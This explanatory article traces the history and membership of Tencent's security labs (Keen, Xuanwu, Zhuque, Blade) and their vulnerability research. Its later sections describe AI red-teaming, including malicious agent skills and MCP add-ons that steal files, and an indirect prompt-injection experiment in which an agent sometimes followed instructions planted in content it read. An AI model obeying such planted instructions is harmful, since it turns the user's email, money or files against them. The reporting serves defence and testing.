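# The Tencent Security Joint Lab and the relations between Keen, Xuanwu, Zhuque and Blade

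## What the Joint Lab is and which labs belong to it

The Tencent Security Joint Lab (腾讯安全联合实验室) is the collective name for seven security research labs at Tencent, the Chinese internet company behind the messaging services QQ and Weixin (WeChat internationally). Tencent introduced the name in 2016. Keen and Xuanwu are two of the seven. Zhuque and Blade, often mentioned alongside them in accounts of Tencent's research, are not on the only known full membership list. They are teams in another unit, Tencent's Security Platform Department.

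"Tencent Security" (腾讯安全) is a brand that Tencent launched in 2014 and uses for both its security products and its research. The Joint Lab is a group of labs under that brand. The Security Platform Department (安全平台部) is a management unit within the company, with a general manager and several teams. A lab such as Keen is a team with its own researchers, head and publications. A team can therefore publish as "Tencent Security" without belonging to the Joint Lab, as Blade does.

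The names add to the confusion. In Chinese the department is 腾讯安全平台部, and the first four characters are also the brand name, so a reader can easily take "Tencent's Security Platform Department" for "the platform department of Tencent Security". Xuanwu and Zhuque are the Black Tortoise and the Vermilion Bird, two of the four guardian beasts of Chinese astronomy, so the two labs sound related even though they belong to different parts of Tencent.

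### Why Tencent looks for flaws in other firms' products

Keen, Xuanwu, Blade and Zhuque all look for vulnerabilities, flaws in software or hardware that an attacker can exploit. Many of the flaws that Tencent's researchers report are in products Tencent does not make. Tencent's English-language security site lists flaws found in the programming language Ruby, in Node.js (software that runs web servers) and in an electric-car charger, where the flaw's type is given as "Free Charging". One of the Ruby entries, from April 2022, is a "double free", in which a program releases the same memory twice. An attacker who can influence what is stored there between the two releases can sometimes take over the program.

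Tencent began working on security because criminals were robbing its users. TechWeb (2020), in *腾讯安全20年“破茧”之路* ("Tencent Security's 20-year road out of the cocoon"), traces this to the years after 2003, when people began paying for decorations and extras on their QQ accounts. Thieves hijacked the accounts, sold the virtual coins in them cheaply and used the identities for advertising, vote-rigging and fraud. From 2005 Tencent added protections to passwords, file transfers and links, and released a program called QQ Doctor to deal with the malware. These measures were not enough, because an attacker could plant a trojan in the browser or another application and reach the QQ account from there.

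A major reason to study other firms' products is that a messaging service is only as safe as the operating system, browser and chips it runs on, and other companies make most of those. When a Tencent researcher finds a vulnerability in Windows or Android and the maker fixes it, Tencent's users are safer too.

Tencent has a commercial motive as well. Tencent Cloud's *Security Expert Service* offers penetration tests, which are simulated break-ins that customers order against their own systems, and it advertises experts from "Tencent's seven security labs". Publicity for a flaw they find in another company's product is good advertising for the service. Tencent also pays outsiders who report flaws in its own products, a practice that TechWeb compares with schemes at Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Apple.

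According to TMTPost (2016), Deng Xin, the director of Tencent Guanjia, the company's security software, said Tencent would not hire anyone for this work, however skilled, who had ever been a "cracker", a person who breaks into systems illegally.

### The date and the seven members

Tencent Security's *产业数字化升级的安全战略官* (roughly, "security strategist for the digital upgrade of industry"), a brochure for business customers, includes a timeline that dates the creation of China's "first joint security laboratory" to 2016. The brochure doesn't give the month, and no launch announcement that does has been found.

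The Joint Lab predates 2017, although it is sometimes dated to around that year. Huanqiu's *腾讯打造互联网安全人才培养闭环成效显著* (2017), a news article of 2 August about training young security researchers, already treats the Joint Lab and its seven heads as established. TechWeb also prints a group photograph of the heads of Tencent's seven security labs, with a caption dating it to 2016, which suggests that there were seven labs from the first year.

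Tencent Security names seven members in the brochure: Keen (科恩), Xuanwu (玄武), Zhanlu (湛泸), Yunding (云鼎), Anti-Fraud (反诈骗), Anti-Virus (反病毒) and Mobile Security (移动安全). Tencent describes their shared task as researching security technology and building systems for attack and defence across six areas: connections, systems, applications, information, devices and the cloud. This remit is too broad to help much in telling the labs apart.

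The brochure containing this list has no date, but is probably from 2019 or shortly after. The last event in its timeline is from 21 May 2019, and Tencent, which was founded in 1998, claims in the brochure to have 21 years of experience in running secure services.

### How Keen, Xuanwu, Blade and Zhuque began

Keen began outside Tencent. Tencent Keen Security Lab says it was founded in January 2016 and describes itself as "transformed from" Keen Team, a security research group that already had a reputation. Keen had been running GeekPwn, a contest in hacking consumer devices, since 2014. The lab treats the older group's record as its own, and its listed achievements include award nominations from 2015, before Tencent had a lab of that name.

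No founding date for Xuanwu has been found, but the lab existed by 10 February 2016, when it was publishing a daily digest of security news under its own name, with Chinese summaries of new tools and research from abroad (Tencent Xuanwu Lab, 2016). Whether Xuanwu is older than the Joint Lab therefore depends partly on the missing month.

Blade is a Security Platform Department team whose origin is also unclear, though for a different reason. The name was in use by 19 December 2017, when Dou (2017), in *Tencent Security Squad Finds Flaw in Google's AI Platform*, reported on the team's work and named Yang Yong as its head. Hu Po's *IoT + AI + 安全 =？*, a set of slides from 2018 or later, credits Blade with much earlier work, including fooling a smart camera at GeekPwn in 2014 and hijacking a drone in flight at the same contest in 2015. Hu was a director of the Security Platform Department and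 led Blade, so he was in a position to know, but the slides do not show that anyone used the name in 2014. He may have been crediting Blade with work the same people did before the team existed, as Keen did for itself.

Tencent Zhuque Lab's *About Us* says the lab was founded in 2019 and is "under Tencent Security Platform Department".

The department in which Blade and Zhuque do their research had been handling Tencent's own defences for some time. Its general manager in 2018 was Yang Yong, whom Dou named as Blade's head. According to HITB's *Yong Yang General Manager, Tencent Security Platform Department*, a speaker biography from a security conference, he also founded the Tencent Security Response Center, and Hu was that centre's first head. Hu's slides end with the address of Tencent's security site, where the company describes the work as "Antihacking, monitoring and analyzing security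 threats of Tencent".

### The reorganisation of 2018

Tencent reorganised its whole business, including security, in the autumn of 2018. Chinese accounts call the change "930", after 30 September, and Tencent (2018) set out the plan in a press release the next day. Tencent broke up three of its business groups (Social Network, Mobile Internet and Online Media) and created two: the Platform and Content Group, for consumer services such as QQ, news and video, and the Cloud and Smart Industries Group, for cloud computing and services to other companies. It kept its other four groups, including the Technology Engineering Group, so the total fell from seven to six, as Caixin Global's *Tencent Refocuses on Business Customers in Major Overhaul* (2018) also reported. Pony Ma, Tencent's chairman, presented the change as a move from the "Consumer Internet" to the "Industrial Internet", in which Tencent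 would sell its technology to companies in other industries.

In the release, Tencent listed "Security" among the core services of its new Cloud and Smart Industries Group, alongside Tencent Cloud, Smart Retail, Tencent Map and Youtu. Tencent adds in its brochure that the change merged its security businesses, which would now serve both companies and consumers.

No source shows which business group any of the seven labs, or the Security Platform Department, reported to before or after the change. The release doesn't mention Keen, Xuanwu, Blade, the Joint Lab or the department, and "Security" in its list may mean the products on sale, the people who research attacks, or both. Yang's biography says he was a vice president of Tencent Cloud Computing as well as the department's general manager, but this is only weak evidence that the department reported to the cloud group, and it is no evidence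 about Keen or Xuanwu.

Tencent continued to present the labs and the Security Platform Department as different bodies after the reorganisation. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *TenSec 2018* (2018), a May 2018 announcement for Tencent's international security conference, names Keen and the department as separate hosts. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *TenSec 2019* (2019) names the same two, eight months after the merger.

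### The evidence that Zhuque and Blade stand outside the seven

The case is stronger for Blade than for Zhuque, because Blade was active under that name by December 2017, well before the brochure, and Tencent still left it off the list of seven. Press coverage is consistent with this. In 2017, Huanqiu introduced Keen and Xuanwu each as a lab of the Joint Lab. Its 2018 report on a security conference in Vancouver, *腾讯安全玄武实验室揭秘 JTAG 调试新内容*, covers talks by a Xuanwu researcher and two Blade researchers. The report correctly presents both talks under the Tencent Security brand, but it introduces the Blade researchers as members of "the Security Platform Department's Blade team", without mentioning the Joint Lab.

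Zhuque cannot have been an original member, because it did not exist until 2019. The brochure is weaker evidence on whether it joined later. Tencent may have drawn up the list before Zhuque opened or in its first months, and an omission at either point would mean little. The argument that Zhuque did not join later has to rest on its statement that it belongs to the Security Platform Department, and on signs that Tencent kept the department and the seven labs separate afterwards.

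The clearest of those signs is a TechWeb article of 14 January 2020, posted on TechWeb's blog at the developers' site CSDN. It describes a cloud security research group for which Tencent drew more than 300 people from "the seven security labs and the Security Platform Department". There would have been little reason to list the department separately if its teams had been among the seven. The article is close to advertising in tone and worth little as an independent check on Tencent. That hardly matters here, because a flattering article is likely to follow the company's own way of counting the labs.

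Tencent Cloud was still offering the expertise of "seven security labs" in May 2026, seven years after Zhuque's founding. It did not name them, and Tencent could have closed or merged one lab and replaced it with another. No later list has come to light that includes Zhuque or Blade, or that names all seven labs and leaves them out. Blade's absence in 2019 is therefore documented, but Zhuque's position outside the group today is a fairly safe inference.

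## How the labs divide their work and share a name

Tencent Security assigns the six areas to the Joint Lab as a whole and does not say which lab covers which area. Talks and papers by each lab's researchers are a better guide to what that lab covers.

Three of the less famous labs sent speakers to a Tencent developers' conference in Beijing in November 2019, according to Huanqiu's *腾讯安全亮相Techo大会 为上云提供完备加密基础设施能力* (2019). Han Zidong of Mobile Security warned that phone apps built partly from web technology can weaken the defences of smart devices on the same local network. Wang Kai of Zhanlu examined "serverless" cloud services, in which customers supply code and the cloud company runs the machines. Le Yuan of Yunding spoke about blockchain security, although the lab's name contains the Chinese character for "cloud" and its field is probably wider than blockchains.

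The Anti-Virus and Anti-Fraud labs have names that describe their work, and little else about them has come to light.

Only two of the seven heads can be matched to their labs. In 2017 Huanqiu identified Wu Shi as the head of Keen and Yu Yang as the head of Xuanwu. TechWeb says that Tencent recruited a third well-known hacker, yuange, for the labs, but not which lab yuange joined. It also says that Ma Jinsong led the team that built Tencent's antivirus engine, which makes him a plausible head of the Anti-Virus lab.

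### Keen and the Tesla

Tencent Keen Security Lab says it works on computer and phone operating systems, applications, cloud computing and connected devices. Its most distinctive work is on cars. In September 2016, Keen showed that it could remotely control some functions of a Tesla Model S, whether the car was parked or moving. In a video described by Fortune (2016), the researchers braked a moving car from a distance, turned on its windscreen wipers and opened its boot.

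A car's electronic units exchange commands over an internal network called the CAN bus. In the Model S, a gateway unit connects that network to the computers that run the screen and the web browser. According to CISA's *Tesla Gateway ECU Vulnerability*, a US government advisory, the gateway did not properly check the software installed on it, so an intruder who had broken in through the browser could then send messages to the CAN bus.

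Keen reported its findings to Tesla before publishing them. Tesla sent its cars an over-the-air software update on 18 September, within ten days of receiving the report, according to the company's statement in InsideEVs' *Hackers Gain Remote Control Access To Model S, Tesla Pushes Security Fix*.

Tesla and Keen described the danger differently. Tesla judged the risk to its customers "very low" in a statement quoted in part in Kaspersky's *Tesla Model S was hacked remotely*, because the browser had to be in use and the car had to be close to a malicious Wi-Fi hotspot and connected to it. The company still planned to pay Keen a reward. Keen's own paper, *Free Fall Hacking Tesla From Wireless To CAN Bus* (Nie, Liu and Du, 2017), reported that the team could get in over the mobile phone network as well as Wi-Fi. If so, distance offered less protection than Tesla suggested. CISA was closer to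 Tesla's view on the difficulty of the attack. It noted that a working attack needed a complex chain of separate break-ins and that it knew of no public one. It rated the flaw's severity 6.8 out of 10.

Keen has since studied other makes. In March 2020 Tencent Keen Security Lab announced that it had wirelessly taken over the entertainment and navigation unit of a 2017 Lexus NX300 and could make the car perform physical actions. Toyota, which makes Lexus cars, confirmed the findings, and Keen held back the full technical report while Toyota worked on a fix. In December 2020 Keen sent its findings on Mercedes-Benz cars to the manufacturer, Daimler. Daimler confirmed them in January 2021, and Keen published them that May, after the fixes had begun to go out. Keen's remote attacks had milder effects on the Mercedes than on the Tesla. They could change the colour of the interior lighting and put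 pictures on the screen.

### Xuanwu and BadTunnel

Xuanwu's best-known finding from the same year is BadTunnel, a Windows flaw that the lab's head, Yu Yang (usually called Yang Yu in English-language sources), found and named. The flaw concerned NetBIOS, a set of services from the 1980s that computers on a local network use to find one another by name. Tencent Xuanwu Lab's *BadTunnel A New Hope* (2016) explains that a computer looking for another one broadcasts the name to the whole local network and waits for a reply. BadTunnel allowed an attacker outside that network to send a false reply, even through a firewall, and so receive data that the victim's computer was supposed to send elsewhere.

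In *BadTunnel*, his slides for the Black Hat security conference, Yu (2016) said the flaw affected every version of Windows back to Windows 95. A web page, an email or a USB stick could set off the attack, and Fortune (2016) reported that it worked through Internet Explorer, Edge, Microsoft Office and other companies' programs. Yu reported the flaw to Microsoft, which paid him $50,000 and released a fix in June 2016. After the fix, Windows stopped using NetBIOS to find the server that supplies its settings for routing web traffic. Microsoft no longer supported older versions such as Windows XP, so Yu advised people still using them to consider switching off the relevant part of NetBIOS.

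Tencent's publicity made both discoveries sound more certain than the researchers had. Yu told Threatpost, for *Patched BadTunnel Windows Bug Has ‘Extensive’ Impact*, that the flaw had "probably the widest impact in the history of Windows". A year later, Huanqiu's article on Tencent's training of young researchers dropped the "probably" and called it the most far-reaching flaw in Windows history. Keen had said that "as far as we know" it was the first to control a Tesla in this way. Tencent Security's brochure omitted that qualification and called the achievement the world's first break-in to a Tesla without physical contact.

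### Where the fields overlap

Keen's and Xuanwu's work overlaps, although the Tesla and BadTunnel cases suggest that Keen studies devices and Xuanwu studies ordinary computers. Both labs look for flaws in Apple's Mac operating system. Huanqiu reported that two Keen researchers were nominated for an award for finding a flaw that gave an attacker greater control of the machine. In January 2021 Xuanwu published a flaw of the same general kind, which also affected iPhones. They have also both worked on browsers and Android phones. Keen broke into Google's Nexus phones through the browser, and Xuanwu tested the privacy apps of the five largest Android manufacturers and found that many protected their users poorly.

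Xuanwu's subjects are more varied than Keen's. Its researchers have written about Adobe's PDF reader, the file-compression program WinRAR, the cryptocurrency Ethereum and, in November 2025, how far quantum computers were from breaking the widely used encryption RSA-2048. Labs also overlap in cloud computing, which Keen claims as a field and Zhanlu's researchers work on. A lab's name therefore identifies fairly well who did a piece of work, but it is a poor guide to the subject, except for cars, where no other lab among the seven visibly rivals Keen.

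### Whose prizes they are

In its brochure, Tencent Security lists "core achievements" under the Joint Lab's name without saying which lab earned each one, but several can be traced to individual labs.

Keen alone won the 2016 Mobile Pwn2Own in Tokyo, a contest in which teams break into fully updated phones using previously unknown flaws. Zhejiang University (2016), which had a current student and a graduate on the team, reports that Keen earned 29 points for installing a rogue app on a Nexus 6P and 16 for stealing a photo from an iPhone 6S. Keen also installed a rogue app on the iPhone, but the app did not survive a restart, so the judges paid for the flaws but gave no points. Keen finished with 45 points, $215,000 and the title "Master of Pwn".

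Tencent also claims in the brochure that its team was the first to win that title three times at Pwn2Own, the main contest. Keen shared at least one of those wins, in 2016, with the team behind Tencent PC Manager, the company's antivirus program. Huanqiu lists PC Manager separately from the seven labs, so even crediting the 2016 win to the Joint Lab as a whole would leave out the PC Manager team.

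Tencent's brochure lists a lifetime achievement award from the Pwnies, annual prizes in the security field, but this entry is more doubtful. Tencent Keen Security Lab records only a nomination, for Wu Shi in 2015, before Keen joined Tencent, and no evidence of a win has been found.

TAV, the antivirus engine on the same list, is older still. According to TechWeb, Tencent, like most Chinese security companies at the time, relied on other firms' engines until Ma's team built one in about six months in 2011. It detected viruses well but used more memory than the engine it was meant to replace, and the team spent over a year reworking it. By mid-2012, about four years before the Joint Lab existed, it was good enough to put PC Manager in the top group in outside tests.

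### The TCTF contest and the A\*0\*E team

Tencent started a hacking contest called TCTF in 2017. CTF stands for "capture the flag", a type of competition in which teams break into specially prepared systems to find hidden pieces of text. According to the official credits, Tencent Security launched the contest, the Joint Lab hosted it, Keen ran it, and 0ops, a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, assisted. This is one of the few activities in which Tencent gives the Joint Lab a role of its own, though it is unclear what hosting involved, since Keen ran the contest.

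Tencent says TCTF grew quickly, with more than 3,500 team entries over its first three contests. It also says TCTF was the only event in mainland China to offer a place in the DEF CON capture-the-flag final three years in a row. DEF CON is a hacker conference in the United States, and its final is among the most prestigious capture-the-flag contests.

In July 2017 a new team called A\*0\*E came third in that final. Much of the team came from universities, though Huanqiu called it Tencent's. Keen led it, with Wu Shi as mentor, and it combined a squad from several Tencent departments with 0ops, AAA and a Fudan University team. AAA, from Zhejiang University, had won TCTF's contest for newcomers. A third of A\*0\*E's members were still students. Tencent had worked with 0ops at DEF CON the year before, when their combined team, which also included Blue-Lotus, came second.

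The contest was also a way to find recruits. Under the Hundred Talents Plan (百人计划), the best TCTF players were to receive guidance from the heads of all seven labs and from experienced security teachers. Tencent would then place them, according to their interests, in one of the labs or with the teams behind its security programs. Partner companies would also offer internships and jobs. Huanqiu reported this as a plan in August 2017. It is unknown how many students the lab heads went on to mentor.

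### How the researchers sign their work

The Joint Lab's name appears much more often in publicity than in research. For example, Huanqiu reported that the speakers who presented the Tesla attack at Black Hat in 2017 came from the "Tencent Security Joint Lab Keen Lab", but Nie and colleagues signed their paper as "Keen Security Lab of Tencent".

Xuanwu's credit lines have changed over the years but have never included the Joint Lab. In 2016 the lab called itself "Tencent Xuanwu Lab". By November 2018 its researchers were signing as "Tencent Security Xuanwu Lab", as Yuebin Sun did in a 2020 post on a personal blog about flaws in Adobe's PDF reader for the Mac. The longer name also appears in Black Hat's 2021 speaker list, next to "Tencent Blade Team". Xuanwu's English-language blog then published nothing for more than four years. When posts resumed in November 2025, the name was "Tencent Xuanwu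 Lab" again, and the lab was still using it in February 2026.

The "Tencent Security" prefix may date from the reorganisation of autumn 2018, when Tencent merged its security businesses, but Tencent does not seem to have imposed it on every lab at once. Keen was still "Tencent Keen Security Lab" in its Lexus study of March 2020, but was "Tencent Security Keen Lab" in its Mercedes study of May 2021.

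### A research organisation or a label

The best evidence that the labs coordinate their research is the large cloud security group that TechWeb described. Its work ranged from the cloud's basic infrastructure and firmware to customers' data and applications, more than any one lab could cover. But the group also drew on the Security Platform Department, which is outside the Joint Lab, and TechWeb credits Tencent, not the Joint Lab, with setting it up. A\*0\*E and the shared Pwn2Own title are similar cases. Tencent's security researchers clearly work together, and they work with colleagues outside the Joint Lab as readily as with those in it.

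The case that the Joint Lab is a label is stronger. No source names a director, budget or research programme for it, and none of the papers and posts from Keen and Xuanwu described here carries its name. It does appear in a sales brochure, a student contest and a mentoring plan. TechWeb also presents the founding of the seven labs as Tencent's response to a shortage of skilled people, a way to recruit hackers of Yu and Wu's standing.

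Tencent uses the labs to sell penetration tests, which fits this reading, although the wording is now inconsistent. On the sales page that Tencent Cloud had online in May 2026, the passage about the seven labs is almost identical to one in *Strengths*, a Tencent Cloud help page last updated in August 2022. The 2026 page may therefore be unrevised old text, so it is weak evidence that there were still seven labs. Tencent Cloud's *Penetration Testing Service* describes the testers as coming from "Tencent Cloud security labs", with no number. The most recent version, Tencent Cloud's *Service Advantages*, updated on 13 August 2026, keeps much of the older text about the service but describes the staff only as a team of experts and does not mention the labs.

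## Which labs work on AI security

Zhuque is the only one of the four labs whose stated purpose is AI security, but it was not the first Tencent team to work on the subject and is not the only one working on it now.

AI security means finding and fixing vulnerabilities in AI models, the software that runs them and the agents built on them. An agent is an AI system that uses tools, files and other software to carry out tasks. AI for security means using AI to do security work, such as finding vulnerabilities in ordinary software.

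A project can be both AI security and AI for security. Tencent Zhuque Lab has a system of cooperating AI agents, the Red Teaming Bot, that searches for vulnerabilities automatically. The lab's work with it on OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, was both, but its work on the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, was only AI for security.

### Zhuque's stated mission

Tencent Zhuque Lab says it focuses on AI security and lists four subjects: large language models, agents, the use of AI in security work, and the detection of AI-generated text and images. The third subject goes slightly beyond AI security in the strict sense. The lab has published a book, *AI Security: Technology and Practice*.

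It is unclear whether Zhuque had this focus when it opened in 2019. The lab gives its founding date and its present field in the same sentence, but that doesn't show it worked in the field from the start. Its English-language archive, *All Articles*, goes back only to September 2025.

Zhuque's products include the AI Threat Matrix, a catalogue of ways to attack AI systems that the lab calls the world's first. A security researcher known as nEINEI claims in a set of slides to have completed the industry's first AI threat matrix in 2020. If this is the same matrix, Zhuque was probably working on AI within about a year of its founding. But nEINEI describes their employer only as an internet company, so the connection is a guess.

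### How A.I.G tests AI systems

Zhuque's main tool is A.I.G (AI-Infra-Guard), an open-source platform that developers can use to test their own AI systems. The lab's September 2025 article *Time for an AI Health Check?* describes three kinds of test.

A.I.G can check the software that runs a model for known flaws. Many companies install this software on their internal networks and then neglect to update it. A.I.G identifies the software's components and their versions, compares them with a database of vulnerabilities and suggests fixes.

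Another examines add-ons that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. An add-on advertised as a way to look up share prices might secretly read the user's files and steal passwords. A.I.G uses an AI agent to inspect the add-on's code for nine categories of risk.

The remaining test measures how well a model resists misuse. A.I.G sends the model hundreds or thousands of prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, then produces a score and a record of each failure, which the developer can use to strengthen the model. Zhuque argues that such tests are necessary because the filters guarding large models are usually much smaller models, which are less able to interpret text than the large ones.

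### What Zhuque's scans found

In September 2025 Tencent Zhuque Lab reported that it had used A.I.G to scan thousands of MCP projects from public marketplaces and Tencent's own businesses. It found more than 4,000 security risks and coding flaws. The scan was automated and one project can have several flaws, so the total does not show how many projects were dangerous.

Tencent Zhuque Lab's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) describes a larger scan of nearly 50,000 "skills", which are packages of instructions, often with code, that let an agent do a particular task. The skills came from ClawHub, OpenClaw's official marketplace, which had grown from fewer than 2,000 skills in January 2026 to about 50,000 in April. Early in the year, attackers had put 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub, and users had installed them about 247,000 times. ClawHub removed them and introduced security checks before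 Zhuque's scan.

Zhuque counted 15,427 developers, but the 20 most prolific had published 5,422 skills between them. One account had published 955 in three months, and Zhuque thinks its owner most likely generated them from templates. The skills contained links to 29,196 different domains. Zhuque reports that 27,818 skills, or 74.6%, declared a need for network access, which implies a total of about 37,300 skills rather than 50,000. The percentage may cover only the skills whose permissions A.I.G could read.

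Most of these numbers describe opportunities for abuse rather than actual abuse. Zhuque acknowledges that there is nothing wrong with a skill connecting to the internet, but it worries about skills that can both read a user's files and send data out, because theft by such a skill would look much like normal use.

The scan also found more direct evidence that ClawHub's checks were inadequate. One skill had passed them even though its operator could have used it to run any code on the user's computer. Each of the skill's actions looked reasonable by itself, but A.I.G analysed them together and rated the skill high-risk. The operator's server was no longer reachable, so Zhuque had to simulate it to demonstrate the danger. The lab advises users to be cautious about authors who have published more than 200 skills, to check that a skill's permissions fit its purpose and to remove skills they rarely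 use.

Scanners disagree, so a single scanner's verdicts need some caution. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *Who is the strongest gatekeeper for Agents?* (2026) cites OpenClaw's comparison of three scanning methods on 67,453 skills. The sets of skills flagged by any two methods overlapped by at most 10.4%, and 81.9% of all flagged skills were flagged by only one method.

In response, Zhuque built SkillTrustBench, a benchmark for scanners, with Wu Baoyuan's research group at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen. The researchers developed its 5,520 test cases from a pool of 62,652 real skills, adding attacks to some. The benchmark includes harmless skills that look suspicious, so a scanner that flags everything does badly. In the first comparison, Cisco's scanner had a false-alarm rate of 24%, while NVIDIA's raised fewer false alarms but missed the most malicious skills. Zhuque did not enter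 A.I.G in this comparison, so the results are little evidence of how reliable its April scan was.

### The DeepSeek Harness test

Tencent Zhuque Lab's *A.I.G Red Team's DeepSeek Harness test* (2026) is a controlled experiment, and its results are easier to interpret. DeepSeek Harness is an open-source framework for building agents, which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had released as a developer preview. Zhuque tested its resistance to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or other material, and an agent that reads the material may follow them as if they came from its user.

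The researchers gave the agent ordinary tasks, such as summarising a web page, and planted an unrelated instruction in what it had to read. They combined 35 attack goals with 16 kinds of content, each presented both as plain text and as a file, to make 1,120 cases. They ran every case once with the instruction unaltered and once with each of 12 variations, making 14,560 runs. The agent ran on the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, without added protections. Its tools for sending email, transferring money and taking other sensitive actions were simulations that only recorded what it tried to do.

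Zhuque judged each run using both a program that applied fixed rules and an AI model that read the records. The attack fully succeeded in 5.6% of runs by the program's count and 5.3% by the model's. The difference was larger for partial successes, which made up 2.0% of runs by the program's count and 7.3% by the model's.

The overall rate combines two very different results. For three of the 35 goals, the agent only had to write a particular response, and the attack succeeded 35.7% of the time by the AI model's count. For the other 32, the agent had to use a sensitive tool in the way the attacker wanted, and the rate was 2.5%. So more than half of all the successes came from the three easy goals, which made up less than a tenth of the runs. The 2.5% is the better estimate of how often such an attack would lead to a harmful action, and it is still high for an agent with access to someone's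 email or money.

The form of the content also mattered. One kind of content never succeeded as plain text but succeeded in 25.5% of runs when it arrived in a file, by the rule-based count. A developer who tests an agent only with plain text could miss a weakness like this.

Zhuque recommends that developers keep track of which content came from outside, require separate authorisation before an agent uses a high-risk tool, and review skills and plug-ins as carefully as other code. The design of DeepSeek Harness already has places for several of these controls. The experiment did not measure how much the controls would help. It also did not include a rival framework, so it doesn't show whether DeepSeek's is more vulnerable than others.

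### Blade and TensorFlow

Blade worked on AI security more than a year before Zhuque existed. In December 2017 it reported a flaw in TensorFlow, Google's free software for building AI models. Dou reports that Yang Yong, then Blade's head, said an attacker could use the flaw to take over an AI application, steal its designers' work or invade users' privacy. Blade sent Google the details and asked it to fix the code.

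TensorFlow's list of security advisories credits Blade with finding at least two flaws in 2018, in versions up to 1.7. One let a specially made configuration file make the program access memory incorrectly. The other came from an outdated version of a component called Snappy. The list does not connect them with the December 2017 flaw, but they may well have come from the same research.

These were ordinary programming errors, not weaknesses in how a model learns or makes decisions. Finding them still counts as AI security work, because an attacker can compromise an AI system through the software that runs it. A.I.G's check for outdated components addresses the same problem.

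The Security Platform Department was working on AI security through Blade before it set up Zhuque. Blade's current work on AI is less clear. *Another Road Leads to the Host* (Qian, 2021), a Black Hat slide deck, dates Blade's founding to 2017 and lists its fields as connected devices that use AI, mobile devices, cloud virtualisation and blockchain. But the talk was about NVIDIA software that lets several virtual machines share a graphics chip. Zhuque may have taken over the department's work on AI software by then, but no source says so.

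### Keen and Tesla's Autopilot

Keen went further than Blade by misleading an AI system's perception. It broke into Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, in 2018. Its *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot*, published on 29 March 2019, described two ways to fool the system's image recognition. Zhuque was also founded in 2019, but the month is unknown, so it is unclear whether Keen's paper came first.

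Autopilot used a neural network to detect rain from camera images. Keen made it turn on the wipers with a specially prepared image. Keen also put stickers on the road that made the system misread the lane markings and steer the car into the oncoming lane.

Tesla dismissed both results as unrealistic. It said Keen had shown the image on a television placed directly in front of the windscreen, and that a driver could override Autopilot at any time by steering or braking. The objection is convincing for the wipers but weaker for the lane markings, where it depends on the driver noticing the mistake in time. Tesla did not mention a fix for either problem.

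Keen also steered the car with a wireless gamepad, even when the driver had not turned on Autopilot. Keen had to break into the Autopilot computer first, so this work belongs more with its other car hacking than with AI security. Tesla said it had fixed the main vulnerability in 2017 and released another security update in 2018, both before Keen reported this research.

No later AI research by Keen is known, but that is weak evidence that the lab stopped doing it. Tencent Keen Security Lab has posted nothing on its English-language blog since the Mercedes study of May 2021, and it may be publishing elsewhere in Chinese. Yunding's talk on blockchains doesn't show whether that lab works on AI.

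### Xuanwu's work on AI security

Tencent Xuanwu Lab is the clearest case of a Joint Lab member that now works on AI security. In December 2023 it published a method for hiding private information in prompts on the user's own device, before it reaches a language model. In August 2025 it presented research at Black Hat on how attackers could take control of AI agents through prompt injection. In January 2026 it announced a serious flaw in ComfyUI-Manager, an add-on for a visual tool for building AI workflows. Attackers without an account could have used the flaw to break into a computer. The developers fixed it after Xuanwu reported it.

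Two publications followed in February 2026. One is about "ghost dependencies", Tencent Xuanwu Lab's name for a risk in AI-written code. Most programs depend on packages of code that other people wrote. AI coding agents can now choose a program's technology for the user, and their choices are not always safe. Xuanwu tested widely used coding agents and the models behind them, and warned that a bad choice can have lasting effects that are hard to notice.

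The other is a white paper on AI web crawlers. AI services often look things up online using a browser on the company's own servers, so an attacker who compromises that browser gets into the data centre rather than one user's laptop. After testing several large AI products, Xuanwu recommended removing browser features that the service doesn't need and isolating the browser while it runs. It also released an open-source tool, SEChrome, to help companies do this.

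### Atuin and Corvus AI

Xuanwu has also done substantial work on using AI for security. It says it was studying this before ChatGPT appeared, and in January 2024 it described an AI system that investigates alerts from a company's security software. Its best-known system now is Atuin, which searches for vulnerabilities automatically. In August 2025, Atuin found a serious flaw in gnark, a code library for zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it.

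Xuanwu has also tested Atuin on CyberGym, a benchmark in which AI systems try to reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software. Atuin solved 1,265 of 1,506 tasks, or 84.0%, with one attempt at each. It ran on GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Zhipu had reported 68.7% for the same model with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Xuanwu suggests that system design, security skills and control of the workflow can add a great deal to a model's abilities. That is plausible, but the comparison can't show which of these mattered, because Atuin and Claude Code may differ in all three. Xuanwu and Zhipu also ran their tests separately, and may have allowed different amounts of time or computing power. To find out which factor mattered, Xuanwu would have to change one part of Atuin at a time and repeat the test under the same conditions.

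A newer model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, later reached a similar score of 84.5% on CyberGym, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). Xuanwu was one of eight universities and security organisations that helped Zhipu test the model on real software. Together they found 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 projects, including some in Android, Windows and macOS, and Zhipu submitted them to China's national vulnerability databases. The article does not break down the total by partner, so Xuanwu's share is unknown.

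Zhuque has a system with a similar purpose, Corvus AI, which it developed with the TencentOS Security Team. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *SCTPhantom* (2026) describes how Corvus AI helped to find an 18-year-old flaw in Linux's code for SCTP, a network protocol. Linux sometimes kept using a piece of memory after releasing it, which a user with limited rights could exploit to gain full control of the computer. The search followed a research plan that set out which parts of the code to examine, and Corvus AI divided this plan into smaller tasks.

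Zhuque identified the flaw on 12 July 2026 and reported it privately the same day, with a tested patch. A fix entered Linux's networking code on 24 July, and the Linux developers announced the vulnerability on 4 August. Zhuque has since credited Corvus AI with finding another Linux flaw, Vghost, which also lets a user gain rights they should not have.

### Links between Zhuque and the Joint Lab

Zhuque and the seven labs have only one known direct link on AI. In the September 2025 article on A.I.G, Tencent Zhuque Lab thanks Keen for its "professional collaboration", along with WeChat's security centre and a team called FIT Security, but does not say what Keen contributed. The TencentOS team that helped develop Corvus AI is not one of the seven.

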